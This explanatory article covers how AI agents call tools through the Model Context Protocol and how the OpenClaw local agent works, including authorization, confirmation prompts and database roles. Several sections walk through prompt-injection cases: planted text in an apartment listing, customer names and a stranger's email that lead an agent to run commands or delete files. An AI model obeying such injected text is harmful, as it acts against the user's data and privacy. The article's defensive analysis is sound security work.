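# Agent-to-tool protocols and open-source AI agents that run on a developer's own machine

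## Agents, tools and why a common protocol was wanted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model completes a task by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or queries a database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools and data to AI applications. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and its main competitors now support it too. Since early 2026, many people have also run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers, where an agent can often read private files, use stored passwords and run commands. MCP makes it easy to give a model more tools, and a local agent uses those tools on the computer where a person keeps their data, so the risks of both start with how a model comes to take actions.

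### How a model that writes text comes to act

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email, so the application around it has to. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, describes the exchange as a loop:

1. The application sends the model the user's message, along with a name, a text description and a list of inputs for each available tool.
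2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its inputs.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the model a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model replies with something other than a tool call, usually a final answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates this with a question about the weather in Paris. The developer has described a weather tool that takes a location. The model first outputs a call to that tool with "Paris" as the location. The application looks up the temperature and returns 25 degrees, and the model then writes a sentence for the user. For a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider can run the whole loop on its own servers, but usually the developer's code runs the tool.

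The model receives a tool's description before using it and the result afterwards, both as text, but never the code behind the tool. In OpenAI's system, the descriptions go into the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and count toward the limit on how much text the model can process at once. OpenAI therefore suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

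An agent usually does more than make a single tool call, such as checking the weather. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) gives the example of an assistant that plans an international trip from a prompt of a few words. It works out the user's location and the nearest international airport, retrieves visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary. The result of one call shapes the next, and no programmer needs to fix the order in advance.

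### The integration problem

Different organisations run the flight search, the visa database and the calendar that such an assistant needs, and each service has its own interface. Without a shared standard, the developers of every AI application have to write a separate connector for every service. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, states the problem as N × M connectors for N applications and M services, against N + M implementations of one protocol. For 10 applications and 50 services, that means 500 connectors or 60 implementations. An eleventh application would require 50 more connectors without the protocol, or one more implementation with it.

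The figure of 500 is an upper bound, since few applications need every service. It also doesn't measure the work each connector takes. Whoever writes an MCP server, the program that offers a service's tools, still has to translate between the protocol and that service's own interface. A developer with only one application saves nothing by this count, since 50 connectors would become 51 implementations. The saving comes from reuse, when one team writes a server and strangers plug it into their own applications. Reuse makes MCP attractive, but it also leads people to run servers written by others without reading the code.

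Describing a service in words so that a model can use it predates MCP. Schlapbach traces the idea to Schema-Guided Dialogue, a framework that Google introduced in 2019. Earlier booking assistants worked from a fixed list of services, and adding a restaurant or an airline usually meant collecting new training data. Google's dataset, with more than 20,000 conversations across 20 domains, instead gave the model a plain-language description of each service at the time of use, so a single model could handle services absent from its training. MCP's tool descriptions do the same job, which depends on the model treating them as accurate.

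### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic. Mike Krieger, then the company's chief product officer, recalled in the launch statement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) that it began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's own teams had. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced it publicly, along with ready-made servers for systems including Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, and named the payments company Block as an early adopter. The first working version was entirely local. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* how the Claude desktop app started each server as a process on the user's own computer and exchanged messages with it.

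MCP began as one AI company's standard, but Anthropic's competitors also announced support for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did so on 26 March 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called this notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, then announced support for the Gemini models, as Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* reported. By December 2025, Bachman and Berenberg were describing MCP as a common standard on Google's cloud blog, in *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* (2025).

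That same month, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced the protocol's transfer to a new fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after the Linux kernel. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the fund, and MCP's existing maintainers kept their role in running the project. In *MCP Is Growing Up*, Angie Jones (2026), the foundation's vice-president, gives the commercial reason for neutral ownership: it makes MCP "a shared standard rather than a branded integration format". The maintainers released a substantially redesigned specification on 28 July 2026, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

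### Other ways to give a model tools

MCP is one of several ways to extend a model, and developers often combine them.

The weather example illustrated function calling, the exchange between an application and one vendor's model. OpenAI and Anthropic each define their own format for it, so a developer who wants to support both vendors has to handle both formats. MCP connects the application to the services. The model writes a call in its vendor's format, and the application's MCP component translates it into a protocol message for the server. A developer with one model and a handful of private tools doesn't need MCP.

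The command line is a simpler way to connect a model to other programs. Anthropic publishes the definition of a tool called bash, which lets Claude ask the application to run shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system. This one tool can reach almost any program on the machine without a server or connector. Anthropic trained Claude on this exact definition and reports that the model calls it more reliably than an equivalent that a developer might write. The drawback is that, whereas a weather tool accepts only a location, a shell command can do nearly anything the user's account permits unless something outside the model prevents it.

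A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs for an agent to follow when doing a task. It may specify which commands to run and in what order, and the agent then runs them with tools it already has. The unsigned overview *OpenClaw* describes OpenClaw's skills as plain text files on the user's machine.

Agent2Agent (A2A), the best-known agent-to-agent protocol, lets one agent pass work to another, which may belong to a different organisation and have its own model and tools. MCP instead links an agent to tools. In *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Dubach recommends adopting MCP first because it is more mature, and adding A2A only when work has to cross between agents or organisations. On that view the protocols are complementary, and a person running a single agent at home has little need for A2A.

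### Local agent, open code, local model

Descriptions of agents like OpenClaw often conflate three properties: the agent program runs on the user's own machine, its source code is open for anyone to read and change, and the model it uses runs on the user's machine. Any of these can be true without the others. The term "local agent" refers only to where the agent program runs.

OpenClaw is open source and runs locally, but it usually relies on a model in somebody else's data centre. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* states that not all data stays local. Session records, memory files and settings stay on the user's machine, while messages to the model go to providers such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic documents a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Claude Code, which runs locally but sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network.

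A local agent that uses a remote model can send it the contents of files as well as what the user types. When the agent reads a contract to answer a question about it, the contract's text comes back as a tool result, and step 4 of the loop puts that result into the next request to the model. The text then leaves the computer, although the user never uploaded it. How long the provider keeps the text depends on its terms. For Claude Code, Anthropic's standard retention period is 30 days for commercial customers and five years for consumers who allow it to train on their data.

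Open code partly helps with this by letting outsiders check what the program sends and where. For example, the OpenClaw project says that by default its foundation receives only a daily update check containing the software version and a few facts about the computer, and anyone can check this claim against the code. But the agent's code doesn't show what a model provider does with the text it receives.

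A user can close the gap by running the model at home as well. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a guide to running OpenClaw this way, and says that no data then leaves the machine unless the user adds cloud services or other outside connections. Such connections are common. Someone who talks to the agent through WhatsApp or Slack, for example, still sends every message through that company's servers. For comfortable use, OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or an equivalent set of graphics processors, at around $30,000. It says that a single 24-gigabyte graphics card can handle only lighter prompts, and slowly. The same page warns that small or heavily compressed models raise the risk of prompt injection, so a user who switches to one for privacy may end up with an agent that outsiders can mislead more easily.

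### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads, which the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. A user asks an AI to research apartments that meet certain criteria, but someone has planted text in one listing to make the AI choose it whatever the user's preferences. The AI then recommends a worse apartment. Whoever planted the text could do this without access to the user's computer or account, just by writing something the AI would read.

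Older technologies had a related weakness. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* how the phone system fixed this in the 1980s by moving commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. This also has a proper fix, because a database engine handles commands and data differently and a programmer can specify which is which.

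A language model has no such separate channel. It only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The user's request and the apartment listing arrive in one stream. Applications mark which part came from the user and which from a tool, but the marks are more text for the model to interpret. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal states and found that models identify the source of a passage largely by its style, even when the label contradicts it.

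Whether this is permanent is disputed. David C regards the confusion as inherent to the technology and doubts that anyone will fully remove it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, treat it as a feature of present designs. In a standard model, each token starts as the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Their method applies a fixed rotation to those numbers when the token is data, so instructions and data differ from the first layer of the network. Averaged across the models they tested, this cut the success rate of injected instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. This is an improvement, but still some way short of a boundary between instructions and data. The tests also used single exchanges rather than agents working in a loop, and the method needs the application to know in advance which text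 is data. For an agent that is not always clear, because a user may reasonably ask it to follow the setup instructions in a file, and a skill consists of instructions in a file.

Developers also train models to give the user's words priority and add filters that look for suspicious text. Planted text is harder to filter when it reads like an ordinary request, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion and pretexts that fraudsters use on people. The damage from a successful injection depends on the tools the model can call. An assistant that can only recommend apartments will at worst recommend a bad one. For an agent that can do more, David C advises developers to assume that the attacker has direct access to all of its tools.

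## How a request travels through the Model Context Protocol

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent which customers' renewals failed last week. The records are in a PostgreSQL database, and a colleague has written an MCP server that can query it. In MCP's terms, the host is the AI application, here the coding agent. The client is the component inside the host that turns the model's tool calls into MCP messages, and the server is the program that offers the tools.

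The company and its records are fictional, but the messages follow the specification of 28 July 2026, which is still current. The maintainers have moved to two releases a year and aim to publish the next on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

### Finding the tool and calling it

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a convention in which a request names a method and carries an ID, and the reply repeats the ID so that the sender can match the two. The client first asks which tools the server has. (Real requests also carry a block called `_meta`, with the protocol version and the client's capabilities.)

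```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server answers with a list, which here has one entry:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "query_billing",
        "description": "Run one SQL query on the billing database. Renewal attempts are in the table renewals.",
        "inputSchema": {
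          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "sql": { "type": "string", "description": "The query to run" }
          },
          "required": ["sql"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool only within this server. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, so the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page advises clients to add a prefix that tells them apart. The model reads the `description` to decide whether the tool fits the question, but the protocol has no step that compares the description with the tool's code. The `inputSchema` lists the inputs and their types so that software can check each call. Here the check only requires that the query be present and be text, so a query that would delete the table passes.

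The host passes the name, description and schema to the model along with the developer's question. The model writes a query, and the client sends it on:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_billing",
    "arguments": {
      "sql": "SELECT customer, reason FROM renewals WHERE status = 'failed' AND attempted_on BETWEEN '2026-11-23' AND '2026-11-29'"
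    }
  }
}
```

The server runs the query and returns the rows:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Harbour Dental: card expired\nOak Lane Books: insufficient funds"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `resultType` field is new in this version. The value `complete` means the server has finished, and the other core value, `input_required`, means it needs more input before it can finish. The `content` goes back to the model, which writes the answer for the developer. Customers usually type their own company names when they sign up, so even this reply can bring a stranger's text into the model's input, which is enough for prompt injection.

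If the model had misspelled a column name, PostgreSQL would have rejected the query and the server would have returned the database's error message with `isError` set to true. Under the specification, clients should show such errors to the model, because it can often correct the query and try again. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a JSON-RPC error instead, which models are less likely to be able to fix.

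A server can also return its result as structured data and publish a schema for it, so that software can check that a field called `amount` contains a number. This check covers the shape of the data, so a customer's name passes if it is a string, whatever the customer wrote in it.

### The local run

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports explains that these messages have the same meaning on every transport. The transport determines how they travel and therefore how the server detects that it should answer.

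With the stdio transport, the host's settings contain a command that the client runs to start the billing server as a process on the developer's machine. The client writes each message as one line of text to the server's standard input. The server writes its replies to standard output and, under the protocol's rules, must not write anything else there. Security researchers and the protocol's maintainers disagree over who should check the command that starts the server.

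Under the specification, stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment, which usually means environment variables, named values that a process receives when it starts. For PostgreSQL, the developer might set `PGUSER` and `PGPASSWORD` in the host's settings, and the server then uses them to log in to the database, so no message in this exchange contains a password. The server also doesn't check the caller's identity, because only the program that started it can write to its input.

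Storing the password in the settings file is convenient and initially keeps it out of the model's input. If the same agent has a shell tool, though, it may be able to read the password from that file. The server also usually runs under the developer's account, so it could read the developer's documents as easily as the billing database. MCP does not sandbox the server. The host or the operating system has to provide a sandbox, which is an enforced limit on the files, network and commands a process can reach.

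### The remote run

Now suppose that the company runs the billing server centrally for all its developers. The client connects to it by Streamable HTTP, in which every MCP message is a separate web request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
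Mcp-Name: query_billing

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_billing",
    "arguments": { "sql": "SELECT ..." },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleAgent",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
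    }
  }
}
```

The body is the same call as before, now with its `_meta` block. The headers repeat the protocol version, the method and the tool's name so that machines between client and server can use them. Previously, a load balancer, which spreads requests over several copies of a server, had to decrypt a request and parse its whole body to find out which tool it was for. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change gives this as a reason for putting the information in headers. A company could also set up a gateway that blocks calls to certain tools by checking only the `Mcp-Name` header.

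Relying on the header would be dangerous if it could differ from the body, since a caller could name a harmless tool in the header and another in the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch. Earlier versions of the protocol had no such rule, so the page advises gateways that enforce a policy to reject requests that use them.

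A server on the developer's own laptop can also use Streamable HTTP. If it does, a malicious site open in the developer's browser may be able to send it commands unless the server checks the `Origin` header of each incoming request. The specification requires this check and recommends that a local server accept connections only from the same machine.

### What the token proves

The `Authorization` header contains an access token, which the client obtained through OAuth. OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask users whether one application may, for example, read their calendar in another. It gives the application limited access to the account without giving it the password. The word "bearer" in the header means that anyone who holds the token can use it.

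Two servers are involved. The billing server accepts or refuses requests, and an authorization server, perhaps the company's existing login system, signs people in and issues the tokens. The Model Context Protocol authorization rules lay out the following exchange:

1. The client sends the billing server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorization server. The refusal should also name the permissions the request needs, called scopes, such as `renewals:read`.
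2. The client looks up the authorization server, records its identity and generates a one-time secret.
3. The client opens the developer's browser at the authorization server's page. The developer signs in and approves the access.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code.
5. The client exchanges the code and the one-time secret for an access token.
6. The client repeats the original request with the token, and includes it in every later request to the billing server.

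Somebody who intercepts the code in step 4 can't exchange it for a token without the one-time secret. None of the steps involves the model, and the token doesn't have to enter its input.

Audience binding restricts a token to one server. In steps 3 and 5 the client has to state which MCP server the token is for, and before accepting the token, that server has to check that it is the intended recipient. Without the check, a malicious calendar server that received a developer's token could use it at the billing server to read the renewals. The protocol has required clients to name the server since at least the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It can't force authorization servers to support audience binding, however, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that the benefit depends on that support.

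Another attack is possible because a host may be connected to many servers that use different authorization servers. An attacker who controls one of the authorization servers can try to get the client to send it a code that a legitimate one issued. The July version adopted a defence proposed in Lauber's *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (2026). The authorization server includes its identity in the response in step 4, and the client compares this, character for character, with the identity it recorded in step 2 before it sends the code anywhere. Authorization servers "should" include their identity but don't yet have to. If one neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client goes ahead without the check, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The maintainers expect to require authorization servers to include their identity in a later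 version.

The third rule forbids the billing server from forwarding the developer's token to another service, a practice called token passthrough. To ask the company's payment processor why a card was declined, the server needs a separate token issued by the processor's own authorization server. If forwarding were normal, services would have to accept tokens meant for other services, and audience binding would no longer protect anyone.

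The same separation applies at the database. The billing server typically logs in to PostgreSQL with its own username and password, so every query arrives as the same database user, whichever developer made the request. If that user can read salaries but the developer isn't allowed to, only the billing server can enforce the restriction. A server that fails to do so becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate permissions at the request of someone who lacks them.

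### Asking before a deletion

Having seen the failures, the developer asks the agent to clear out old records. The billing server has a second tool, `delete_renewals`, whose author wants a person to confirm each deletion. The client calls the tool, and instead of deleting anything the server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
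      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete 214 failed renewal records from before 2025?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "opaque-text-from-server"
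  }
}
```

The first call is now over. The host shows the question to the developer, who agrees, and the client makes the same call again with the answer attached and a new ID:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_renewals",
    "arguments": { "before": "2025-01-01" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "action": "accept",
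        "content": { "confirm": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "opaque-text-from-server"
  }
}
```

The server deletes the records and returns a `complete` result. It doesn't have to store anything between the two calls, because the client sends back `requestState` unchanged, with all the information the server needs. The specification calls this pattern a multi round-trip request.

Since `requestState` passes through the client, someone could tamper with it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires the server to protect it cryptographically if it affects what the server will do. `requestState` should also contain the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request, so that approval to delete the records from before 2025 doesn't also cover the records from last week. Someone can still send the same approval twice before it expires.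 Repeating this deletion would delete nothing more, but an approved refund could go out twice unless the server kept a record of it.

The server can count the matching rows and write the confirmation question itself, so the developer sees the number 214 from the database and doesn't depend on the model's summary of what is about to happen. The protocol also requires clients to show which server sent the question and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. Servers may not use such a form to request passwords or access tokens.

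But the server gets back only the action `accept` and the value `true`. This reply doesn't show whether the developer read the question or the host filled in the answer automatically, and the specification describes the client as gathering the information "from the user or other sources". The server therefore depends on the host's settings and on the host reporting the answer accurately. Some clients can't show such questions, and the server isn't allowed to send them any. For those clients, the server's author has to choose between refusing the deletion and carrying it out unconfirmed.

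Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, part of the Python toolkit's documentation, explains that before July 2026, a server that needed an answer during a call sent its own request to the client. Both sides had to keep a connection open while the user decided. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, ran its MCP server without lasting connections, so it couldn't easily ask. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, says its tools can now check with the user first, for example before running a query that would delete data.

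### What changed in July 2026, and why

The confirmation is one part of a larger redesign. Previously, every connection began with a handshake in which client and server exchanged their protocol versions and capabilities. A remote server could then assign a session ID, which the client repeated in later requests. A company running ten copies of the billing server had to send each developer's requests back to the copy that held their session, or give all ten a shared store of sessions. The new version has no handshake or sessions, and each request carries the necessary information, so any of the ten copies can answer it. According to the maintainers, developers who wanted more reliable and scalable servers had asked for this change more than almost any other.

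The change mainly benefits operators of large remote services. A developer running one stdio server on a laptop had no copies to coordinate, though a client can now restart a crashed server and continue without a new handshake. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a client must resend a request with a new ID if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. Resending a query is harmless, but the client can't tell whether the server has already paid a refund, so the server now needs its own way to recognise a repeated request.

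Some work does require memory between calls. A database transaction, for example, is a group of changes that all take effect together or not at all. Under the new version, the server can offer a tool that opens a transaction and returns a handle such as `txn_7f3a`, which the model includes in each later call. The maintainers found that this works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. The drawback is that the handle is part of the same text as everything else the model reads. According to the guidance on tools, servers should check on every call that the caller is entitled to use the handle. If a server has no authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it should be impossible to guess and should expire.

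The specification labels this guidance non-normative, so a server can ignore it and still conform. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, says the redesign eliminates protocol session hijacking but warns that developers now have to build critical security boundaries themselves. Akamai sells security products and so has an interest in such warnings, but the non-normative status of the handle guidance supports this one.

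Tool lists have become easier to cache. In the first exchange, `ttlMs` marked the list as fresh for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, and `cacheScope` barred shared intermediaries from storing it. Servers should also return the tools in a fixed order. Model providers can often reuse their processing of text that repeats between requests, so a stable list makes the agent cheaper to run. A server may no longer vary the list between connections, but it may vary the list by token. If the developer has read-only permission, the server can leave out `delete_renewals`, the tool for deleting records, so that it doesn't appear in the list the model receives.

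Features that only some users need have moved into extensions, which work only when client and server both support them. With the Tasks extension, a server asked for a report that takes an hour to compute can return a handle at once, and the client checks back later for the result. This also lets a caller start heavy computation with one small request and disconnect, a denial-of-service risk that SecurityWeek attributes to servers built on the new specification, not to the protocol itself. Other extensions deliver skills or display interactive forms and charts in a conversation. A draft extension from November 2026 would let the client send a file straight to storage, so that a 100-megabyte PDF doesn't have to pass through the model.

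The maintainers also deprecated three older features, which will keep working for at least twelve months. Roots lets a client tell a server which folders to work in. Developers can instead put the folder in the tool's inputs or the server's settings. Sampling lets a server generate text with the host's model. In future, a server that needs to do this will have to call a model provider directly, usually through its own paid account. Logging sends a server's diagnostic messages to the client. The suggested replacements are the standard error stream for local servers and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such records across systems.

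### What the protocol leaves to implementers

Much of the safety depends on choices outside the protocol, starting with whether the host asks for the user's consent. The Model Context Protocol overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but also that MCP can't enforce such principles at the protocol level. The specification gives words like "must" their binding meaning only when they are in capitals, and this one is in lower case. The page on tools uses capitals, but with a weaker word, saying that there SHOULD always be a human who can refuse a call. A host that runs every tool without asking could therefore still arguably conform to the specification.

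Even with stricter wording, the server couldn't check whether the user had approved a call. The host can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it, but the `tools/call` message looks the same whether the developer considered the prompt, approved it out of habit after many others, or never saw one. The draft extension for files has the host ask the user for approval before a transfer, but when no user is present, Model Context Protocol leaves the decision to "agent policy", meaning the rules someone configured beforehand.

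MCP also leaves it to implementers whether to keep an audit trail, and the project's Model Context Protocol roadmap for 2026 lists audit trails among the problems that companies predictably run into when they deploy it. Each program in the example could record part of what happened. PostgreSQL can log the queries it receives, but under the billing server's username and without the developer's question. The billing server can log which tool the client called. Only the host can record what the developer asked, what the model proposed and whether anyone approved it. With a stdio server on a laptop, the client may ignore even the server's error messages, so a failure may leave no record. The July version does standardise how a request can carry a tracing ID, which makes it possible to join the separate logs if they are kept.

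Authorization is optional as well. The page on Streamable HTTP recommends authentication for all connections, but a remote server can answer requests from anyone and still comply with the specification. When OAuth is used, permissions tend to grow. If the developer's token allows only reading, the server refuses the deletion and names the scope it needs, and the client asks the developer to approve a new token. Under the specification, the client requests the old scopes along with the new one so that earlier operations keep working. Unless the client keeps the two tokens separate, it then sends every later query with a token that also allows deletion, until that token expires.

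Least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the permissions its task needs, therefore depends largely on how people set up the server and the database. Whoever writes the billing server could replace `query_billing`, which accepts any SQL, with a tool that accepts only a start date and an end date. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, and a date is far easier to validate than a query. The narrower tool would be less flexible, since the developer's next question may need a query that nobody anticipated.

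PostgreSQL offers a limit that leaves the flexible tool in place. The company's database administrator can create a role, PostgreSQL's term for a user account or group, that may read one table and do nothing else with it:

```sql
CREATE ROLE renewals_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON renewals TO renewals_reader;
```

If the server logs in as `renewals_reader` and the model writes a query that deletes records, PostgreSQL rejects it based on that role's permissions. This happens whether the model misunderstood the developer, followed an instruction hidden in a customer's name or called the tool without approval. A tool can also carry an annotation that labels it read-only, but the server supplies that label itself, so clients have to treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server.

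PostgreSQL lets administrators define functions that run with their owner's permissions, so the read-only role must not be able to call one that deletes records. The deletion tool needs a separate role with permission to delete, which the server should use only for that tool. A read-only role also doesn't prevent disclosure. The agent can still read every row in `renewals`, send the rows to the model's provider as a tool result and, if it also has a tool for sending email, pass them on to someone else.

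## How an open-source local agent reaches files, commands and databases

The coding agent in the billing example reached PostgreSQL through an MCP server, so the server's author could decide which queries to offer and when to ask for confirmation. An agent that can run shell commands on the developer's computer may not need that server, because it can start the developer's own database program with the password already saved there. A new installation of OpenClaw lets the agent do this without asking.

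### From Clawdbot to a foundation

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay and had renamed it Clawdbot by early January 2026. Later that month it gained more than 20,000 GitHub stars within 24 hours. According to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*, Anthropic then insisted on a new name because "Clawdbot" was too close to Claude. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and, three days later, OpenClaw. He joined OpenAI in February. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted Sam Altman's promise that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support. The project moved to a non-profit foundation in July and released version 2.0 on 30 August.

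Excitement about OpenClaw had faded by then. TechSpot reported that rivals had built OpenClaw's design into products such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork, and that the remaining OpenClaw users mostly used it for narrow tasks, such as watching an inbox or comparing flights.

### Why people still run their own

TechSpot attributes the remaining appeal to ownership, which it describes as "your hardware, your model, your data, no subscription". Steinberger similarly wrote on steipete.me that the foundation would serve people who want to own their data. The agent's memory and skills are files on the user's own disk, so the user can keep them when changing model providers, but a remote provider still receives what the agent reads.

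OpenClaw is free, but the model it uses often isn't. The version 2.0 installer checks the computer for existing ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, paid access keys and local models, so many people who run OpenClaw "without a subscription" probably still pay for one.

Users can also adapt the agent to their own habits. In its post about the 2.0 release, OpenClaw describes an agent that watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In another example, a user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and replies to him. The second task uses two companies' services, which is easier for a program that already has access to both accounts.

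Open code lets anyone check how the program works, but few users could do so alone, so most rely on other people having checked it. Version 2.0 contained over 16,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 933 contributors, which was about half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged.

### The parts of OpenClaw

The system centres on a long-running process called the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* explains that each machine has one Gateway, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other messaging services. The user can also control it from a browser page, a Mac app or the command line. *Gateway*, an independent walkthrough of the code, adds that the same process runs the agent, its memory and its scheduled jobs. Other computers and phones can pair with the Gateway and offer it functions such as the camera, screen recording and location.

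The Gateway sends requests to whichever model the user has chosen and carries out the tool calls the model returns. The most powerful tool, `exec`, runs shell commands. Others read and write files, send messages and operate a web browser. If the user has signed in to a website in that browser, the agent can usually act there without knowing the password. OpenClaw can also act as an MCP host and use tools from MCP servers.

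Persistent memory carries information from one conversation to the next. The agent's working folder contains `SOUL.md` for its personality, `AGENTS.md` for its operating rules, and memory files for lasting facts. The Gateway adds text from these files to the model's input. Version 2.0 can also turn repeated work into new skills. According to the blog post *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy*, skills that pass an automated review can take effect without the user's approval. The post warns that a wrong conclusion saved as experience can affect many later tasks. Users can see which conversations contributed to a memory and can delete the memory without deleting the conversations.

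Scheduled runs let the agent work when nobody has sent it a message. The school-email watcher depends on them because its user wants to hear about the homework without asking.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* says that OpenClaw needs access to root files, passwords, browser history and cookies to function as designed. This overstates what many tasks need, since the school-email watcher, for example, needs only one mailbox and one Telegram chat. But a person who installs OpenClaw for that task on their everyday computer with the default settings also gives it shell access.

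### From a phone to a command

Suppose the developer from the billing example runs OpenClaw on a laptop and messages it on Telegram from a train to ask which renewals failed last week.

1. Telegram delivers the message to the Gateway on the laptop.
2. The Gateway checks the sender. The developer paired this Telegram account during setup, so the message goes through. On most channels, an unknown sender gets a pairing code and the Gateway doesn't process the message.
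3. The Gateway finds the conversation that the message belongs to. It sends the model the message, the earlier conversation, text from the memory files and the available tools.
4. The model replies with a call to `exec`, which contains a command that queries the database.
5. The Gateway checks whether its settings permit the tool, where the command should run and whether someone must approve it. By default, the command runs directly on the laptop without approval.
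6. The operating system starts the command under the same user account as the Gateway.
7. The Gateway returns the output to the model, which writes an answer or calls another tool. The final answer goes back through Telegram.

Step 2 checks who sent the message, but the agent may also read text from people who would fail that check. If the developer asks for a summary of a stranger's email, any prompt injection in the email reaches the model in step 7. Any command the model then requests goes through steps 5 and 6 as if the developer had asked for it.

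OpenClaw's *Security trust model* tells users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage. The project generally closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. By that standard, a stranger's email that makes the agent delete files on a default installation may not count as a vulnerability, since the agent already had permission to delete them.

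### Permissions that come with the account

On a typical personal computer, a program's permissions depend largely on the user account it runs under. A shell command started by an agent can therefore open any of the user's documents, such as last year's tax return, just as a text editor can. Permissions that a program has only because it runs under a user's account, without anyone granting them for the task, are called ambient authority.

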